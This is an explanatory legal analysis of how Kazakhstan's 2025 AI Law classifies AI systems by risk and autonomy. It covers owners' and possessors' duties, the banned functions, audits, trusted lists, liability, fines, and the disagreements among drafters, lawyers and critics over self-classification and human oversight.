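# Risk and autonomy levels for AI systems under Kazakhstan's 2025 AI Law

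## How the law sorts AI systems by risk and by autonomy

Kazakhstan regulates artificial intelligence through one general statute, Law No. 230-VIII, *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or the AI Law. The law sets principles for building and running AI systems, gives duties to the people who own and run them, bans certain functions, and sorts the systems by risk and by autonomy. Risk is how much damage would follow if the system broke down or stopped. Autonomy is whether a person makes the system's decisions, can reverse them, or cannot reverse them. Every system has one of three levels on each scale.

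President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed the AI Law on 17 November 2025, and it took effect on 18 January 2026, according to PwC's client bulletin *Президент подписал Закон «Об искусственном интеллекте»* (2025). *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*, by Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026), lawyers at the Kazakh firm AEQUITAS, describes it as the first specialised AI statute in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc with Russia, Belarus, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan. The bill's opening definitions had reached their final form by September 2025. The Russian text from the Mazhilis, the lower house of parliament, *Об искусственном интеллекте* (2025), begins with the same definition of artificial intelligence that the president signed two months later.

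An earlier draft in Kazakh, the Parliament of Kazakhstan's *Жасанды интеллект туралы*, defined AI partly by its purpose, which was to imitate or surpass human cognitive functions to perform intellectual tasks and search for solutions. The enacted definition drops the purpose and covers the ability to imitate human cognitive functions with results "comparable to or superior to" those of human intellectual work. This definition determines what the risk and autonomy scales apply to. An AI system is any information technology object that runs on one or more AI models. Both scales apply to systems, not models, so under this wording a company that has only trained a language model has nothing to classify until someone builds a system on top of it.

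The Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development is the "authorised body" under the AI Law and fills in the law's details. Among other things, it approves the criteria for treating an information technology object as an AI system. The ministry also leads the state's wider digitalisation work, as the Government of Kazakhstan's *Поручения Президента по цифровизации* (2026) shows.

The law refers throughout to three roles: the owner, who owns the AI system; the possessor, who lawfully holds and runs it without necessarily owning it; and the user, who uses it for a specific function or task. Of these, Article 1, which contains the definitions, defines only the user, and leaves "owner" and "possessor" to their ordinary meaning in property law. The law does not define "developer". The English translation uses both "holder" and "possessor" for a single Russian word, *vladelets*, which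 could be mistaken for two roles. Suppose a hospital leases a diagnostic system from a software company and runs it on its own servers. The company is the owner, the hospital is the possessor, and the radiologist is a user. If the hospital instead logs in to a service that the company runs, the hospital looks more like a user.

### Three levels of risk

Article 17 contains both scales. Its first paragraph ranks systems by their impact on the security of users, society and the state. In the wording of November 2025, which parliament has since amended, the tests are as follows:

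- Minimal risk: disruption or termination of the system "will have minimal impact" on its users.
- Medium risk: disruption or termination may make users' activities less efficient and effective and cause moral harm or material damage. Moral harm is the civil-law term for distress and other injury that is not financial.
- High risk: disruption or termination may lead to a social or man-made emergency, or to significant negative consequences for defence, security, international relations, the economy or a sector of it, users, the country's infrastructure, or the life of individuals.

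The last item sounds narrower in English than in Russian, where the word *zhiznedeyatelnost* refers to people's daily lives and livelihoods. A failure that left a town without heating for a week could qualify even if nobody died.

All three tests depend on what would follow if the system malfunctioned or stopped. This is a sensible way to rank a dam controller or a payment network, where the main danger is an outage, but it works much less well for systems that do harm while running normally. Suppose a bank uses AI to score loan applicants. If the system goes down for a day, loan officers read files by hand and the bank loses some time and perhaps some money, which is medium risk at most. Yet the same system could wrongly reject thousands of applicants while running without a fault, and nothing in the three tests would raise its risk level. One could stretch "disruption" (*narushenie*, which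 can also mean impairment) to cover a system that gives wrong answers because of a defect, but it is hard to stretch it to a system that does exactly what its maker intended. Article 6 still applies to such a system because it prohibits discrimination by AI systems of every level, but the discrimination does not affect the system's risk level.

The wording also leaves smaller gaps. The medium-risk test describes failures that make users less effective and cause them harm or damage. It is unclear whether a system whose failure only slowed users down would be medium or minimal risk. The line between medium and high risk depends largely on the word "significant", for which the AI Law sets no threshold in money, people affected or hours of outage. Effects on users count at every level, so a private service with no role in infrastructure could be high risk if its users depended on it heavily enough.

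### Who assigns the risk level, and under which rules

The owner or the possessor assigns the risk level, and Article 17 does not provide for ministry approval of the choice. The Russian text joins the two roles with "and (or)" but has no rule for when they disagree.

Article 17, however, requires them to follow the "rules for classifying information technology objects". The Russian term for such an object, *obyekt informatizatsii*, comes from the country's older information technology legislation, chiefly the Law on Informatization of 24 November 2015. Within months of the AI Law's signature, on 9 January 2026, the Republic of Kazakhstan (2026) adopted the Digital Code, a general code for the digital environment that uses the term "digital objects" instead. It took effect on 12 July 2026, as an interview in a national newspaper confirms, Казахстанская правда's *Как Цифровой кодекс защищает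 человека в онлайн-мире* (2026). A companion law also adopted on 9 January, No. 256-VIII, renamed the Law on Informatization, which is now the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Cybersecurity* (2015). The companion law also removed the article on the responsible ministry's powers in this field, as shown in a law firm's annotated copy, Заң және Құқық's *Article 7. Competence of the authorized body of the Law On Informatization*. If the classification rules rested on one of those powers, they lost their original legal basis.

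Under Article 20 of the Digital Code, the authorised body compiles and maintains a classifier of digital objects, in which it identifies, categorises, describes and records them. The Code's wording does not establish that this classifier has replaced the older rules. Article 20 does not mention risk levels or those rules, and it describes a different activity. The authorised body keeps a catalogue of objects, whereas under the AI Law an owner or possessor judges the consequences of a failure. The Code's closing article repeals only one earlier statute, the 2003 law on electronic documents and digital signatures. The Code prevails over other laws where they conflict, but a catalogue and a risk test can coexist.

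Law No. 326-VIII of 24 June 2026 amends five provisions of the AI Law, including Article 17(1), according to editorial notes in the Republic of Kazakhstan's official text of the AI Law. The changes take effect sixty calendar days after the amending law's first official publication. According to Baker McKenzie's *Kazakhstan new amendments to personal data legislation* (2026), most of the amending law's data protection provisions take effect on 25 August 2026, and the AI changes very likely take effect the same day.

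The amendment probably only updated vocabulary. All five provisions contained terms from the older legislation, such as "information technology object" and "information systems", which no longer fit the Digital Code. It also seems unlikely that the amending bill was meant to rethink AI risk. According to the file in the Senate of Kazakhstan's *Қазақстан Республикасының кейбір заңнамалық актілеріне цифрландыру, дербес деректерді қорғау, жол жүрісі* (2026), the bill's title referred to road safety and driver training until the Mazhilis adopted it on 28 May, and the Senate dealt with it two weeks later. However, the update may not have been thorough, because Article 17(4) also refers to the legislation "on informatization" and the notes list no change there. The three tests therefore most likely survive in substance, while the reference to the classification rules may well now point to the Digital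 Code. An owner or possessor classifying a system today should check the amended paragraph before relying on the 2025 wording.

The Digital Code also contains a test similar to the high-risk test. Article 33 defines critical digital objects as those whose disruption or cessation leads to an emergency or to significant negative consequences for much the same list of interests, and it adds the unlawful collection of restricted personal data. The cybersecurity authority approves the list of critical objects and the criteria, so an owner's high-risk label does not make a system critical. This matters because Article 17(1) applies the information security requirements for state systems to two groups of high-risk systems: those officially classed as critical infrastructure facilities, and those intended for building up state electronic information resources. A private hospital network's AI system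 could be high risk by its owner's assessment and still fall outside both groups.

### Three levels of autonomy

The second paragraph of Article 17 ranks systems by their independence in making decisions and their impact on the user, but the three definitions use only independence. A low-autonomy system processes data and produces recommendations, forecasts or options, while a person always makes the final choice and carries it out. A medium-autonomy system makes decisions on its own, but a person can still correct or cancel them. In a high-autonomy system, correction or cancellation by a person is "completely excluded or technically impossible".

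In practice, an AI system has low autonomy if a person always makes the final choice. If the system makes some final choices itself, its autonomy is medium when a person can correct or cancel them and high when no one can.

The medium autonomy level is very wide because the article, as worded, does not require that a person have enough time or information to step in. It covers a fraud filter that freezes a bank card at midnight and leaves a clerk to unfreeze it in the morning, as well as a trading program that gives its supervisor half a second to cancel an order. The word "completely" narrows the top level further, because even a remote chance of reversing a decision seems to keep a system out of it. The definitions also refer to what a system is "designed for", so a tool built to advise may not change level when staff accept everything it recommends.

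Article 17 does not specify who assigns the autonomy level. It requires the owner or possessor to assign only the risk level, and its reference to classification rules also covers only risk. Presumably the same people have to assign the autonomy level, since they know the system best, but they have only the three definitions to guide them.

The AI Law adds that the laws of Kazakhstan are to set the specifics of creating and operating high-autonomy systems. The word "laws" is probably deliberate, because elsewhere the AI Law often refers to "legislation", which under Article 2 includes subordinate acts such as ministerial orders. On that reading, only parliament can set these specifics, not the ministry by order. The provision does not prohibit high-autonomy systems in the meantime, and the AI Law itself contains no special rules for them.

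### Three systems on both scales

Risk depends on what happens when a system fails, and autonomy depends on who controls its decisions while it works. Three hypothetical systems show how a system's risk and autonomy levels can differ.

| System | If it fails or stops | Risk level | Who controls its decisions | Autonomy level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop chatbot that suggests products | Shoppers browse the catalogue instead | Minimal | The shopper chooses what to buy | Low |
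| Power-grid controller that staff can override | A region may lose electricity | High | The controller switches lines itself, and staff can reverse it | Medium |
| Power-grid controller that nobody can override | A region may lose electricity | High | The controller switches lines itself, and no one can reverse it | High |

The two grid controllers have the same risk level but different autonomy levels. If the shop let its chatbot hand out small discount codes that no one can withdraw, the chatbot would become a high-autonomy system, but its risk level would stay the same because an outage would still be trivial. A program that only forecasts electricity demand for human dispatchers has low autonomy, but it could be high risk if the dispatchers could not balance the grid without it.

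The law defines the risk and autonomy scales separately, but the same engineering choice can affect both. Suppose that staff at the first power company can run the whole grid by hand as well as reverse individual decisions. Losing the controller might then cause nothing worse than a difficult shift, and the company could argue for medium risk. Only the ability to run the grid without the controller affects the risk level, not the ability to override its decisions. An off switch does not determine the autonomy level either, because an operator may be able to shut a controller down but not undo the decisions it has already made.

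Article 17 also divides AI systems by mode of use into open, closed and local systems. Anyone may use and modify the architecture and parameters of an open system under the user agreement, while access to those of a closed system is restricted. A local system is trained and run on the owner's or operator's own infrastructure, with no connection to public networks.

### Functions banned at every level

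The third paragraph of Article 17 prohibits the creation and operation, on Kazakhstan's territory, of AI systems with any one of seven functions:

1. manipulating people, by subconscious or other methods, so that they cannot make informed decisions or make harmful ones;
2. exploiting a person's vulnerability, for example through age, disability or social status, in order to cause harm or the threat of it;
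3. scoring or classifying people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics;
4. collecting or processing personal data in breach of data protection law;
5. using biometric data to infer race, political views, religion or other traits for the purpose of discrimination;
6. detecting a person's emotions without consent;
7. creating and distributing output that Kazakhstan's laws prohibit.

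Other laws may make exceptions for scoring and for emotion detection. The fourth and seventh items cover conduct that is already illegal, but the ban also makes it unlawful to build or run the system itself. Read literally, the seventh item could cover almost any general-purpose image or text generator, because the ban applies to systems that have a function, whether or not anyone uses it, and almost all such generators can produce something that some law forbids. A court would presumably require more than the capability alone, but Article 17 does not contain that limit.

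The ban is separate from the three risk levels and can apply to a system at any level of risk or autonomy. For example, the shop chatbot from the table would fall under the sixth item if it began to infer customers' moods from their messages without their consent, even though its owner had correctly classed it as minimal risk and it still only suggested products.

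## What owners, possessors and developers must do

Most duties in the AI Law apply to AI systems at every risk and autonomy level. The high-risk label adds only the option of applying to join a government list of trusted systems and, for two groups of systems, stricter information security requirements. Owners and possessors share the duties, and the law does not divide them. If a software company leases a diagnostic system to a hospital, both must manage its risks, and they need a contract to divide the work.

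### Duties at every risk level

Under the general rule in Article 11, anyone who creates or operates an AI system must meet safety and reliability requirements that "exclude the possibility of unforeseen consequences or abuse". No engineer can guarantee that for software that learns from data, so a court would probably expect reasonable care instead. The article does not list the requirements, though technical standards could help define them. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan has approved national standards for artificial intelligence* describes seven, on subjects from system architecture to risk management. But the AI Law does not refer to these standards, so it does not make them compulsory.

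Article 15, in the Republic of Kazakhstan's English translation, is more concrete. Owners and possessors must:

- manage the system's risks;
- keep the system secure and reliable, which includes protecting it from unauthorised access and failures;
- keep documentation that depends on the system's impact;
- support users who have questions about how the system works;
- let users read the user agreement before they start.

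The documentation duty grows with the system's effect on public order and on people's security, rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. This measure is broader than the three risk tests. A loan-scoring system that is medium risk at most still affects applicants' interests even when it works normally, so the bank may need much fuller documentation than the risk level suggests.

According to the legal directory Legal 500, the ministry approves the list of required documents. Khamidullina and Greshnikov, the AEQUITAS lawyers, expect owners of high-risk systems to need comprehensive technical files and audit logs. For critical infrastructure, they also mention descriptions of the architecture, algorithms and data. The AI Law itself contains none of these details. The lawyers argue that documentation should be proportional to impact, which fits the wording of Article 15, but only the ministry's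 list can determine what an owner must document.

Article 16 complements the duty to support users by giving them a right to an explanation of results that affect their rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. Legislation and the user agreement set the procedure, so a company that drafts its own agreement has considerable control over it. Khamidullina and Greshnikov conclude that companies need a support service that can explain the system's logic and take reports of errors. Companies do not have to disclose source code.

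Article 18 describes risk management as a continuous process that lasts for the system's whole life. It has four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and predictable risks of using the system for its intended purpose.
2. Assess the risks of that use and of foreseeable misuse.
3. Take targeted measures to prevent and remove the risks.
4. Update the risks regularly, at least once a year.

The owner of a shop chatbot might list wrong product advice as a known risk, consider whether customers could trick the chatbot into promising refunds, restrict what it can promise, and review all of this within a year. The owner of a power-grid controller has to follow the same four steps. Article 18 does not set a method or a threshold for acceptable risk, or require anyone to send the results to the ministry. Because the process is continuous, the yearly update is a minimum, and a major change to the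 system would presumably call for an earlier update.

Under Article 21, owners and possessors must also ensure that their systems' output complies with Kazakhstan's legislation. The same article makes them responsible for informing users about synthetic content, which means AI-made images, video, audio or text that imitate a person or show events that never happened. Anyone who distributes such content must mark it in machine-readable form and add a noticeable warning.

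The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On amendments and additions to some legislative acts* (2025), a companion law signed the same day, added duties to older statutes. Sellers must tell consumers about the possible risks and safe use of goods and services that contain AI. The personal data law now prohibits automated processing that creates, changes or ends a person's rights, unless the person consents or another law allows it. Whoever processes the data must explain the procedure and its possible consequences, and answer any objection within three working days.

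The rule on automated processing applies only when the organisation handling the data takes no part in the processing. Whether it applies therefore depends on something close to the system's autonomy level, not its risk level. For example, a bank would need an applicant's consent if its software approved loans by itself, but probably would not need it under this rule if loan officers made the decisions with the software's advice.

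### When an owner must suspend or stop a system

Under Article 18(2), owners or possessors must act immediately if they identify a risk that one of the seven functions banned by Article 17(3) will arise. They must take measures to prevent or limit the damage and to protect people's rights. These can include suspending the system or shutting it down permanently. The high-risk label does not trigger this duty, which can apply even to a minimal-risk chatbot.

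Shutdown is only one of the options, so an owner who acts early may be able to take a smaller measure. Suppose a shop learns that next month's update will let its chatbot infer customers' moods from their messages. The shop can keep the chatbot running and either cancel the update or ask customers for consent. If the chatbot already infers moods without consent, the shop must remove the function or switch the chatbot off.

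Article 18(2) does not cover a system that is dangerous but has no banned function. If engineers find that a grid controller may fail in very cold weather, they still have to take targeted measures under Article 18(1) and keep the system reliable under Article 15. Those measures might well include a shutdown, but the AI Law does not mention one there. The Article 18(2) duty could apply almost constantly to text and image generators, though, because nearly all of them carry some risk of producing prohibited output.

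### Stricter security for two groups of high-risk systems

A high-risk system must meet the information security requirements for state systems if it is a critical infrastructure facility or builds up state electronic information resources, such as government databases and registers. This applies even if a private company owns the system, so the rule could cover a contractor whose AI system enters paper land records into a state register.

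The Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan Adopts its First AI Law*, which cites the ministry, describes the rule as covering the most dangerous systems, "those used in government bodies and critical sectors". Article 17 is narrower. Even if banking is a critical sector, the rule does not automatically cover a private bank's fraud filter. The state must have classed it as a critical facility, or the filter must help to build up state data.

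In practice, the rule means security testing, at least for critical facilities. Khamidullina and Greshnikov write that high-risk AI systems of this kind must be tested for compliance with information security requirements. A very similar provision in the companion law amended Article 54(3-3) of the Law on Informatization, adding duties to undergo such a test and to give the information security authority details of the information security audit. The companion law also shortened a deadline in that paragraph from a year to six months.

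The companion law does not reproduce the opening words of Article 54(3-3), which determine who has these duties. The match with the lawyers' account suggests that the duties apply at least to owners of critical facilities. Parliament has since renamed and changed the Law on Informatization, so an owner should check whether the paragraph still reads this way.

The rule also depends on the risk level the owner chooses. If the land-records contractor classes its system as medium risk, the rule does not apply, although the contractor may have the same security duties under its contract or another law.

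### Whether high-risk systems need an audit

Published accounts disagree on whether an audit is compulsory. Mondaq's *AI regulation and the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence in Kazakhstan* describes high-risk systems in general as subject to audits and inclusion in monitored lists. Khamidullina and Greshnikov state more narrowly that the AI Law provides for a mandatory audit of high-risk systems that are critical infrastructure facilities. EY's *Law on artificial intelligence Kazakhstan* (2025) and Legal 500 mention an audit only for high-risk systems whose owners apply for the trusted list.

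Article 19(2) requires an audit from owners and possessors who apply for the trusted list. Article 20 covers how auditors work and does not extend the requirement to anyone else. An owner who classes a system as high risk but does not apply for the list therefore has no audit duty under the AI Law. The text of the law supports the descriptions by EY and Legal 500, while Mondaq's overstates the audit requirement.

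Khamidullina and Greshnikov may still be right about critical infrastructure, but because of a different law. The amended Article 54(3-3) requires a report on an information security audit, which implies that someone must carry one out. If that paragraph covers critical facilities, their owners probably do need an audit. The duty would come from the facilities' critical status, so it would not extend to other high-risk systems.

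Private auditors carry out Article 20 audits under the general rules for auditing information systems, which EY identifies as ministerial order No. 263 of 13 June 2018. Article 20 adds two subjects that an ordinary security audit need not cover: whether the training data is of good quality and lawfully used, and whether the system has any banned functions. It does not require the auditor to check the owner's choice of risk level.

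Parliament's June 2026 amendments changed the reference to the audit rules, according to the notes in Kazakhstan's official text, so an applicant should confirm which audit rules now apply.

### How a system gets on a trusted list

The government body for each sector, such as health or transport, compiles its own trusted list. Under Article 19, the lists are meant to ensure trust and spread good practice, and the ministry sets the procedure. CADE's *Kazakhstan introduces audit requirement for high-risk AI systems* and Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan introduces mandatory audits for high-risk AI systems* summarize the procedure introduced in 2026. The two summaries overlap so closely that they probably share a source.

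An applicant submits a formal request, documents confirming intellectual property rights in the system, and a positive audit conclusion. The sector body has ten working days to examine the system's purpose, functionality and documents. If everything is in order, the body adds the system to the list and publishes the entry within five working days. If something is missing or inconsistent, the body notifies the applicant, who can correct the documents and resubmit them for a faster review.

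Ten working days is long enough to read a file but hardly long enough to test a complex system, so the auditor does most of the checking. Possessors could find the intellectual property requirement difficult to meet. For example, Article 19 allows a hospital that leases a diagnostic system to apply, but the hospital would presumably need the software company's help to prove the rights.

The AI Law does not make listing a condition of using a high-risk system or give listed systems any legal advantage. CADE describes listed systems as "considered suitable for deployment", which could suggest that other systems are unsuitable or unlawful. Digital Watch's headline refers to "mandatory audits", but its text connects the audit only with the lists. Neither summary gives the ministerial order's number or mentions a sector body that has already published a list. The practical value of a listing will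 depend on whether buyers, insurers or government customers start to ask for it.

### What developers are responsible for

The AI Law does not define developers or list their duties, but Article 8(2) makes everyone involved in creating and operating AI systems responsible for the systems' activities and results, according to their role and at every stage of the system's life. Several other provisions also cover both creation and operation, including the safety standard in Article 11 and the ban on the seven functions. A developer who still owns a system has all the duties in Article 15. The law is unclear mainly about developers who have sold their system or who supply only a model or component.

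Article 8(2) refers to responsibility "as established by the laws" and sets no penalty or standard of proof itself, so an injured person needs another statute to make a claim. Article 24 refers compensation claims to the Civil Code, but Khamidullina and Greshnikov observe that the Code has no special rules for harm caused by the autonomous actions of AI systems. The claimant would have to rely on ordinary tort law and prove an unlawful act, fault and a direct causal link. The lawyers consider it "virtually impossible" to prove the fault of a particular programmer or owner when the harm results from multi-layered machine learning.

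On the lawyers' reading, a developer is liable on general grounds for the part it played. They assume this covers technical correctness, security and compliance with legal restrictions when the system is built. They also argue that developers should be strictly liable, without proof of fault, for defects in a system's architecture, including missing safety mechanisms and built-in bias. The AI Law does not contain such a rule. It would spare claimants the hardest task, proving fault, but it could also make a developer pay for harm that careful work would not have prevented.

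Khamidullina and Greshnikov write that owners and possessors can be at fault in other ways, such as when a company uses a consumer chatbot to score borrowers or fails to test for bias among its own clients. They expect users to be liable mainly for deliberate unlawful acts.

The lawyers' main example is a bank that uses a supplier's software to assess creditworthiness. The software rejects a client based on incorrect or discriminatory data, and the client challenges the decision. A court might then ask whether the supplier trained the model properly, whether the bank could check how it worked, and whether the bank supervised it adequately. Depending on the answers, the bank and the supplier could share liability. The lawyers treat the bank as the owner. If the bank only licensed the software, it might be the possessor, and the supplier would be both developer and owner, with its own duties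 to manage risk and keep documentation.

Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva, a former Mazhilis deputy who took part in drafting the AI Law, gives contracts a larger role. She told the newspaper *Vremya* in August 2026 that AI is an auxiliary tool and that whoever has to make a decision is responsible for its quality. In her view, the developer, possessor or user is responsible for the quality of the system itself to the extent set out in the contract for buying or using it. The bank and its supplier can agree in advance who pays for a badly trained model, but their contract does not settle the rejected client's claim, because the client never signed it. A company that compensates a client might use the contract to recover the money from its supplier, which is one reason Khamidullina and Greshnikov advise companies to review their existing agreements. They also recommend voluntary liability insurance.

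### Fines and enforcement

Article 30 of the AI Law leaves penalties to other laws. Parliament added Article 641-1 to the Code of Administrative Offences, and Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence* describes two offences in it. An owner or user commits one if they mislead people by not disclosing that AI produced some content. The other is using AI in a way that harms people's health or well-being, or that results in false, discriminatory or otherwise harmful information.

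Kazakhstan calculates fines in units called monthly calculation indices, or MCI, and one MCI is 4,325 tenge in 2026. The Qazaqstan Monitor gives these amounts for a first violation:

| Offender | Fine in MCI | Fine in tenge |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 15 | 64,875 |
| Small business or non-profit organisation | 20 | 86,500 |
| Medium-sized business | 30 | 129,750 |
| Large business | 100 | 432,500 |

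At 500 tenge to the US dollar, the largest of these fines is 865 dollars. Khamidullina and Greshnikov call the fines "not significant" for medium and large businesses and expect reputational damage to matter more. The Qazaqstan Monitor adds that fines may rise for a repeat violation within a year, and that the authorities can then suspend or ban a large company's AI system. For a bank or a telephone company, losing a system it depends on could cost far more than any fine in the table.

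The two offences, as Orda.kz describes them, do not cover most of the duties in Articles 15 and 18. An owner who skips the yearly risk update, keeps no documentation or chooses too low a risk level commits neither offence unless harm or undisclosed AI content is involved. But Khamidullina and Greshnikov point out that a company without documentation, logs and internal controls will struggle to show an inspector or a court that it took reasonable precautions.

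Their review, current to 23 June 2026, cites no fine or court ruling under the new rules. It contrasts court practice on AI with the well-developed practice on personal data breaches, where courts frequently find companies liable. The first successful claims over AI systems may therefore rely on data protection law, at least where personal data is involved.

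## Where drafters, lawyers and critics disagree on classification and human control

### What each side argues

Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva, a former deputy who helped draft the AI Law, believes it puts responsibility in the right place. She told Vladislav Shpakov of *Vremya* that whoever has to make a decision answers for it, even when AI helps. If a bank hands loan decisions to software, or a ministry hands over benefit decisions, it still has the duty to decide, so an injured person always has someone to pursue.

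Shpakov describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger to buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, although the airline had no such rule. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate system whose wrong answers did not automatically count as the airline's position. A Canadian tribunal rejected that defence in 2024, and under Smyshlyayeva's principle the defence would fail in Kazakhstan too.

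She also defends the law's generality, saying that high-autonomy systems have their own legal regimes in each sector. Drones, for example, already fall under aviation and transport legislation, which she says sets out requirements and liability in more detail. This fits Article 17(2), which leaves the specifics of high-autonomy systems to other laws. Parliament has kept adding to the transport rules. The June 2026 law that amended the AI Law also covers "advanced technologies in transport", according to its title in the Senate of Kazakhstan's records, and a blog post on Astana Hub (2026) mentions unmanned systems among the law's subjects.

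The weakness of this argument is that sector laws depend on the type of machine, not its autonomy level. For example, a drone whose pilot can overrule it is subject to detailed rules, even though it has medium autonomy at most under Article 17(2). High-autonomy systems are not covered by such rules in sectors where parliament has not legislated.

Practising lawyers accept the scheme and worry about mistakes in applying it. GRATA International's *Digital Compliance 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new legislation, warns businesses of "grey areas" and of an "autonomy trap" for online platforms. A company can read the definitions in good faith, choose the level that suits it best and be wrong. Khamidullina and Greshnikov are more positive, arguing that the AI Law mostly formalises requirements companies already faced and that clear rules make Kazakhstan more predictable for investors.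 They advise each company to keep a single register of the AI software it uses, which it would need anyway to classify its systems.

Vyacheslav Katz, a network security expert whom Shpakov interviewed, is far less impressed. He says companies read the law very carefully, and he fears they concluded that "nobody particularly owes anybody anything". He understands why the state would leave specialised disputes to experts. But he argues that because the ministry writes the rules while owners set the terms for using their systems, liability for AI errors is in practice left to contracts. Neither party to a contract wants that liability, and the law does not make them allocate it, so they leave it out. Katz adds that the law does not require owners of high-risk systems to insure themselves either.

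Shpakov describes how responsibility can become unclear when a government agency buys an AI system. In his example, one company built the model, another installed it, an operator loaded the data, and an official signed a document based on the output. Smyshlyayeva's principle places responsibility on the official or the agency, but the official may have had the least chance of spotting an error in it.

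Shpakov overstates what the law requires. He writes that high-risk systems need audits, but the audit duty applies only to applicants for a trusted list. He also writes that an owner must suspend any high-risk system that threatens serious harm, but the suspension duty concerns the banned functions. His case is therefore stronger than he makes it. Katz's summary still goes too far, because the yearly risk update and the labelling of synthetic content are definite duties, although the law is vague about how well an owner must perform them.

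### Whether owners can set their own risk level

The main argument for letting owners and possessors classify their own systems is that they know better than officials what would happen if a system stopped, and the risk level depends on this. A power company, for example, can tell more easily than an official in Astana whether its dispatchers could balance the grid without their forecasting program. Most duties are the same at every level, which also reduces the incentive to cheat.

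Critics can answer that owners are most tempted to understate risk where the classification matters, because an owner who chooses medium risk avoids the AI Law's stricter security rule. The Digital Code has since closed most of that gap. Under Article 33(3), in the Republic of Kazakhstan's translation, privately owned digital objects must meet cybersecurity requirements if they are critical or serve to build up state digital resources. The provision does not mention AI risk levels, so a contractor whose AI system enters land records into a state register has security duties whichever level it chooses.

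Outside those two groups, nobody routinely checks the owner's choice of risk level. Article 13 gives the ministry "control and supervisory functions", which may be enough for it to question that choice, but the AI Law contains no procedure for correcting a risk level and no duty to report one. The sector bodies that compile trusted lists see only systems that their owners already classify as high risk. If an owner wrongly chose "minimal", no auditor would review the system, and the mistake would probably be discovered only after a failure.

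The ministry could settle much of this dispute by asking independent engineers to classify a few hundred systems without seeing the owners' choices. If the owners' levels were consistently lower than the engineers', self-classification would be failing and the ministry would need inspectors. If they were sometimes lower and sometimes higher, the problem would more likely be the definitions, and a numerical threshold for "significant" consequences would help more. It would also help to know how many serious outages involved systems that their owners had classed as minimal or medium risk. Kazakhstan has not published figures on either question.

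### Who the "person" is in a low-autonomy system

A system has low autonomy if a person always makes the final choice. GRATA International says the owner of an online marketplace would be making "a fundamental legal error" to conclude that its recommendation feed has low autonomy because the algorithm only suggests products and the shopper decides whether to click or buy.

GRATA argues that the definition relies on the international concept of "human-in-the-loop", in which a person approves what a system does before it takes effect. It says that person has to be an operator connected with the system's owner, not a customer reacting to advertising. The feed's function, in its view, is to select and display products, not to buy them. The feed does this within milliseconds, so no employee can approve each display. GRATA concludes that the feed makes decisions autonomously.

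The wording of Article 17(2) does not settle the matter in GRATA's favour. The Russian text uses *chelovekom*, "by a human being". Elsewhere the law uses "owner", "possessor" and "user" for those roles, so the plain word "human" seems to include a shopper. The definition also expressly covers systems that produce recommendations, which is an ordinary description of a product feed.

The grammar gives GRATA more support. The article refers to systems "the final choice and actions of which" a person always carries out. If "of which" refers to the recommendations, the choice is between the products on the screen, and the shopper makes it. If it refers to the systems, the choice is the system's own, which for a feed is what to display. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 products and shows a shopper 20. The shopper chooses among the 20, but no person chose to leave out the other 9,980, which is hard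 to reconcile with the word "always".

Both sides could also use Kazakhstan's companion law, which treats the processing of personal data as automated when the database's owner, its operator and third parties take no part. A customer's click would not count as human participation under that definition. GRATA could argue that the two laws should take the same approach. The marketplace could reply that parliament named the organisation's side in the companion law but chose not to in Article 17(2).

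Under GRATA's reading, a navigation app would also not have low autonomy, because no employee approves each route it suggests, even though the driver can ignore every suggestion. The lowest level would cover mostly workplace tools, such as a program that advises a doctor or a loan officer. The drafters may have intended this, but they could have said so in a few words. On the text alone, the marketplace's reading is slightly stronger for a simple list of suggestions. GRATA's reading is more persuasive for a feed that determines what people can find at all, such as a news feed.

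The feed's classification matters less than the phrase "autonomy trap" suggests. Even on GRATA's reading, the feed would probably have medium autonomy, since staff can correct what it shows next, and the AI Law attaches no extra duties to that level. GRATA says companies feel safe at the low level because the bans in Article 17(3) are "primarily aimed at high-autonomy systems". It is unclear whether GRATA shares that belief, but the bans apply at every level, so a low-autonomy label would not exempt a feed that manipulates shoppers.

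A court ruling on a recommendation feed would be the best evidence of what "person" means. The ministry could clarify the term sooner by publishing worked examples for each level. The drafting file might also help, if an explanatory note or an earlier version of the paragraph shows whose choice the drafters meant.

### Whether the law requires effective human oversight

Article 8(1) obliges the owner, possessor "and/or" user to keep continuous control over an AI system throughout its life, to an extent that depends on their role. The law does not define control. An earlier draft required a system always to be under the control of all three. The Institute of Parliamentarism, parliament's research body, objected in its comments on the bill that owners can adjust, monitor and update a system, but ordinary users can change only the settings they have access to. It also argued that an owner should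 not be in breach merely because nobody is constantly watching a system running in automatic mode. The institute proposed making owners' duties depend on the system's autonomy level.

The enacted wording addresses the objection about users by tying control to each person's role. It does not adopt the proposal on autonomy, so the article requiring human control is not linked to the scale that measures it. The duty is also hard to reconcile with high-autonomy systems, whose decisions nobody can reverse. If those systems are lawful, "control" must sometimes mean only monitoring them or being able to switch them off.

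Article 9 more broadly requires anyone who operates an AI system to preserve "human autonomy and free will in decision-making". When a hospital uses a diagnostic program, this duty could protect the doctor's judgment, the patient's consent or both. Shpakov points out that the law does not require a person to properly check the algorithm's conclusions and then make the final decision in strategically important fields.

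The rights of people affected by a decision are more specific, but they have gaps. The draft that the institute reviewed gave every individual subject to an AI-assisted decision a right to information about the processing and about how to object. The enacted Article 7(2) gives this right to "the user". A loan applicant whose file a bank employee runs through a scoring program may not count as a user, and so may have to rely on other laws.

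Article 5(3) of Kazakhstan's Digital Code requires that people be able to exercise control over automated decisions that affect their rights. Article 43 covers fully automated decisions, which it defines as those made "without human involvement in assessing the circumstances or approving the result". The person concerned can learn that an algorithm was involved and receive an explanation of the main factors. If the decision has legal consequences or may affect their rights and legitimate interests, they can also request a review in which an authorised specialist takes part. All these rights apply only "in the cases and in the manner" that other legislation prescribes.

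The other protection is the limit on automated processing in Article 19-1 of Kazakhstan's *On Personal Data and their Protection* (2013). The institute had asked for clear deadlines and a way to overturn mistaken decisions. Article 19-1 sets a deadline for answering objections and provides a right of appeal, but it neither requires a human to reconsider the case nor sets a standard for doing so.

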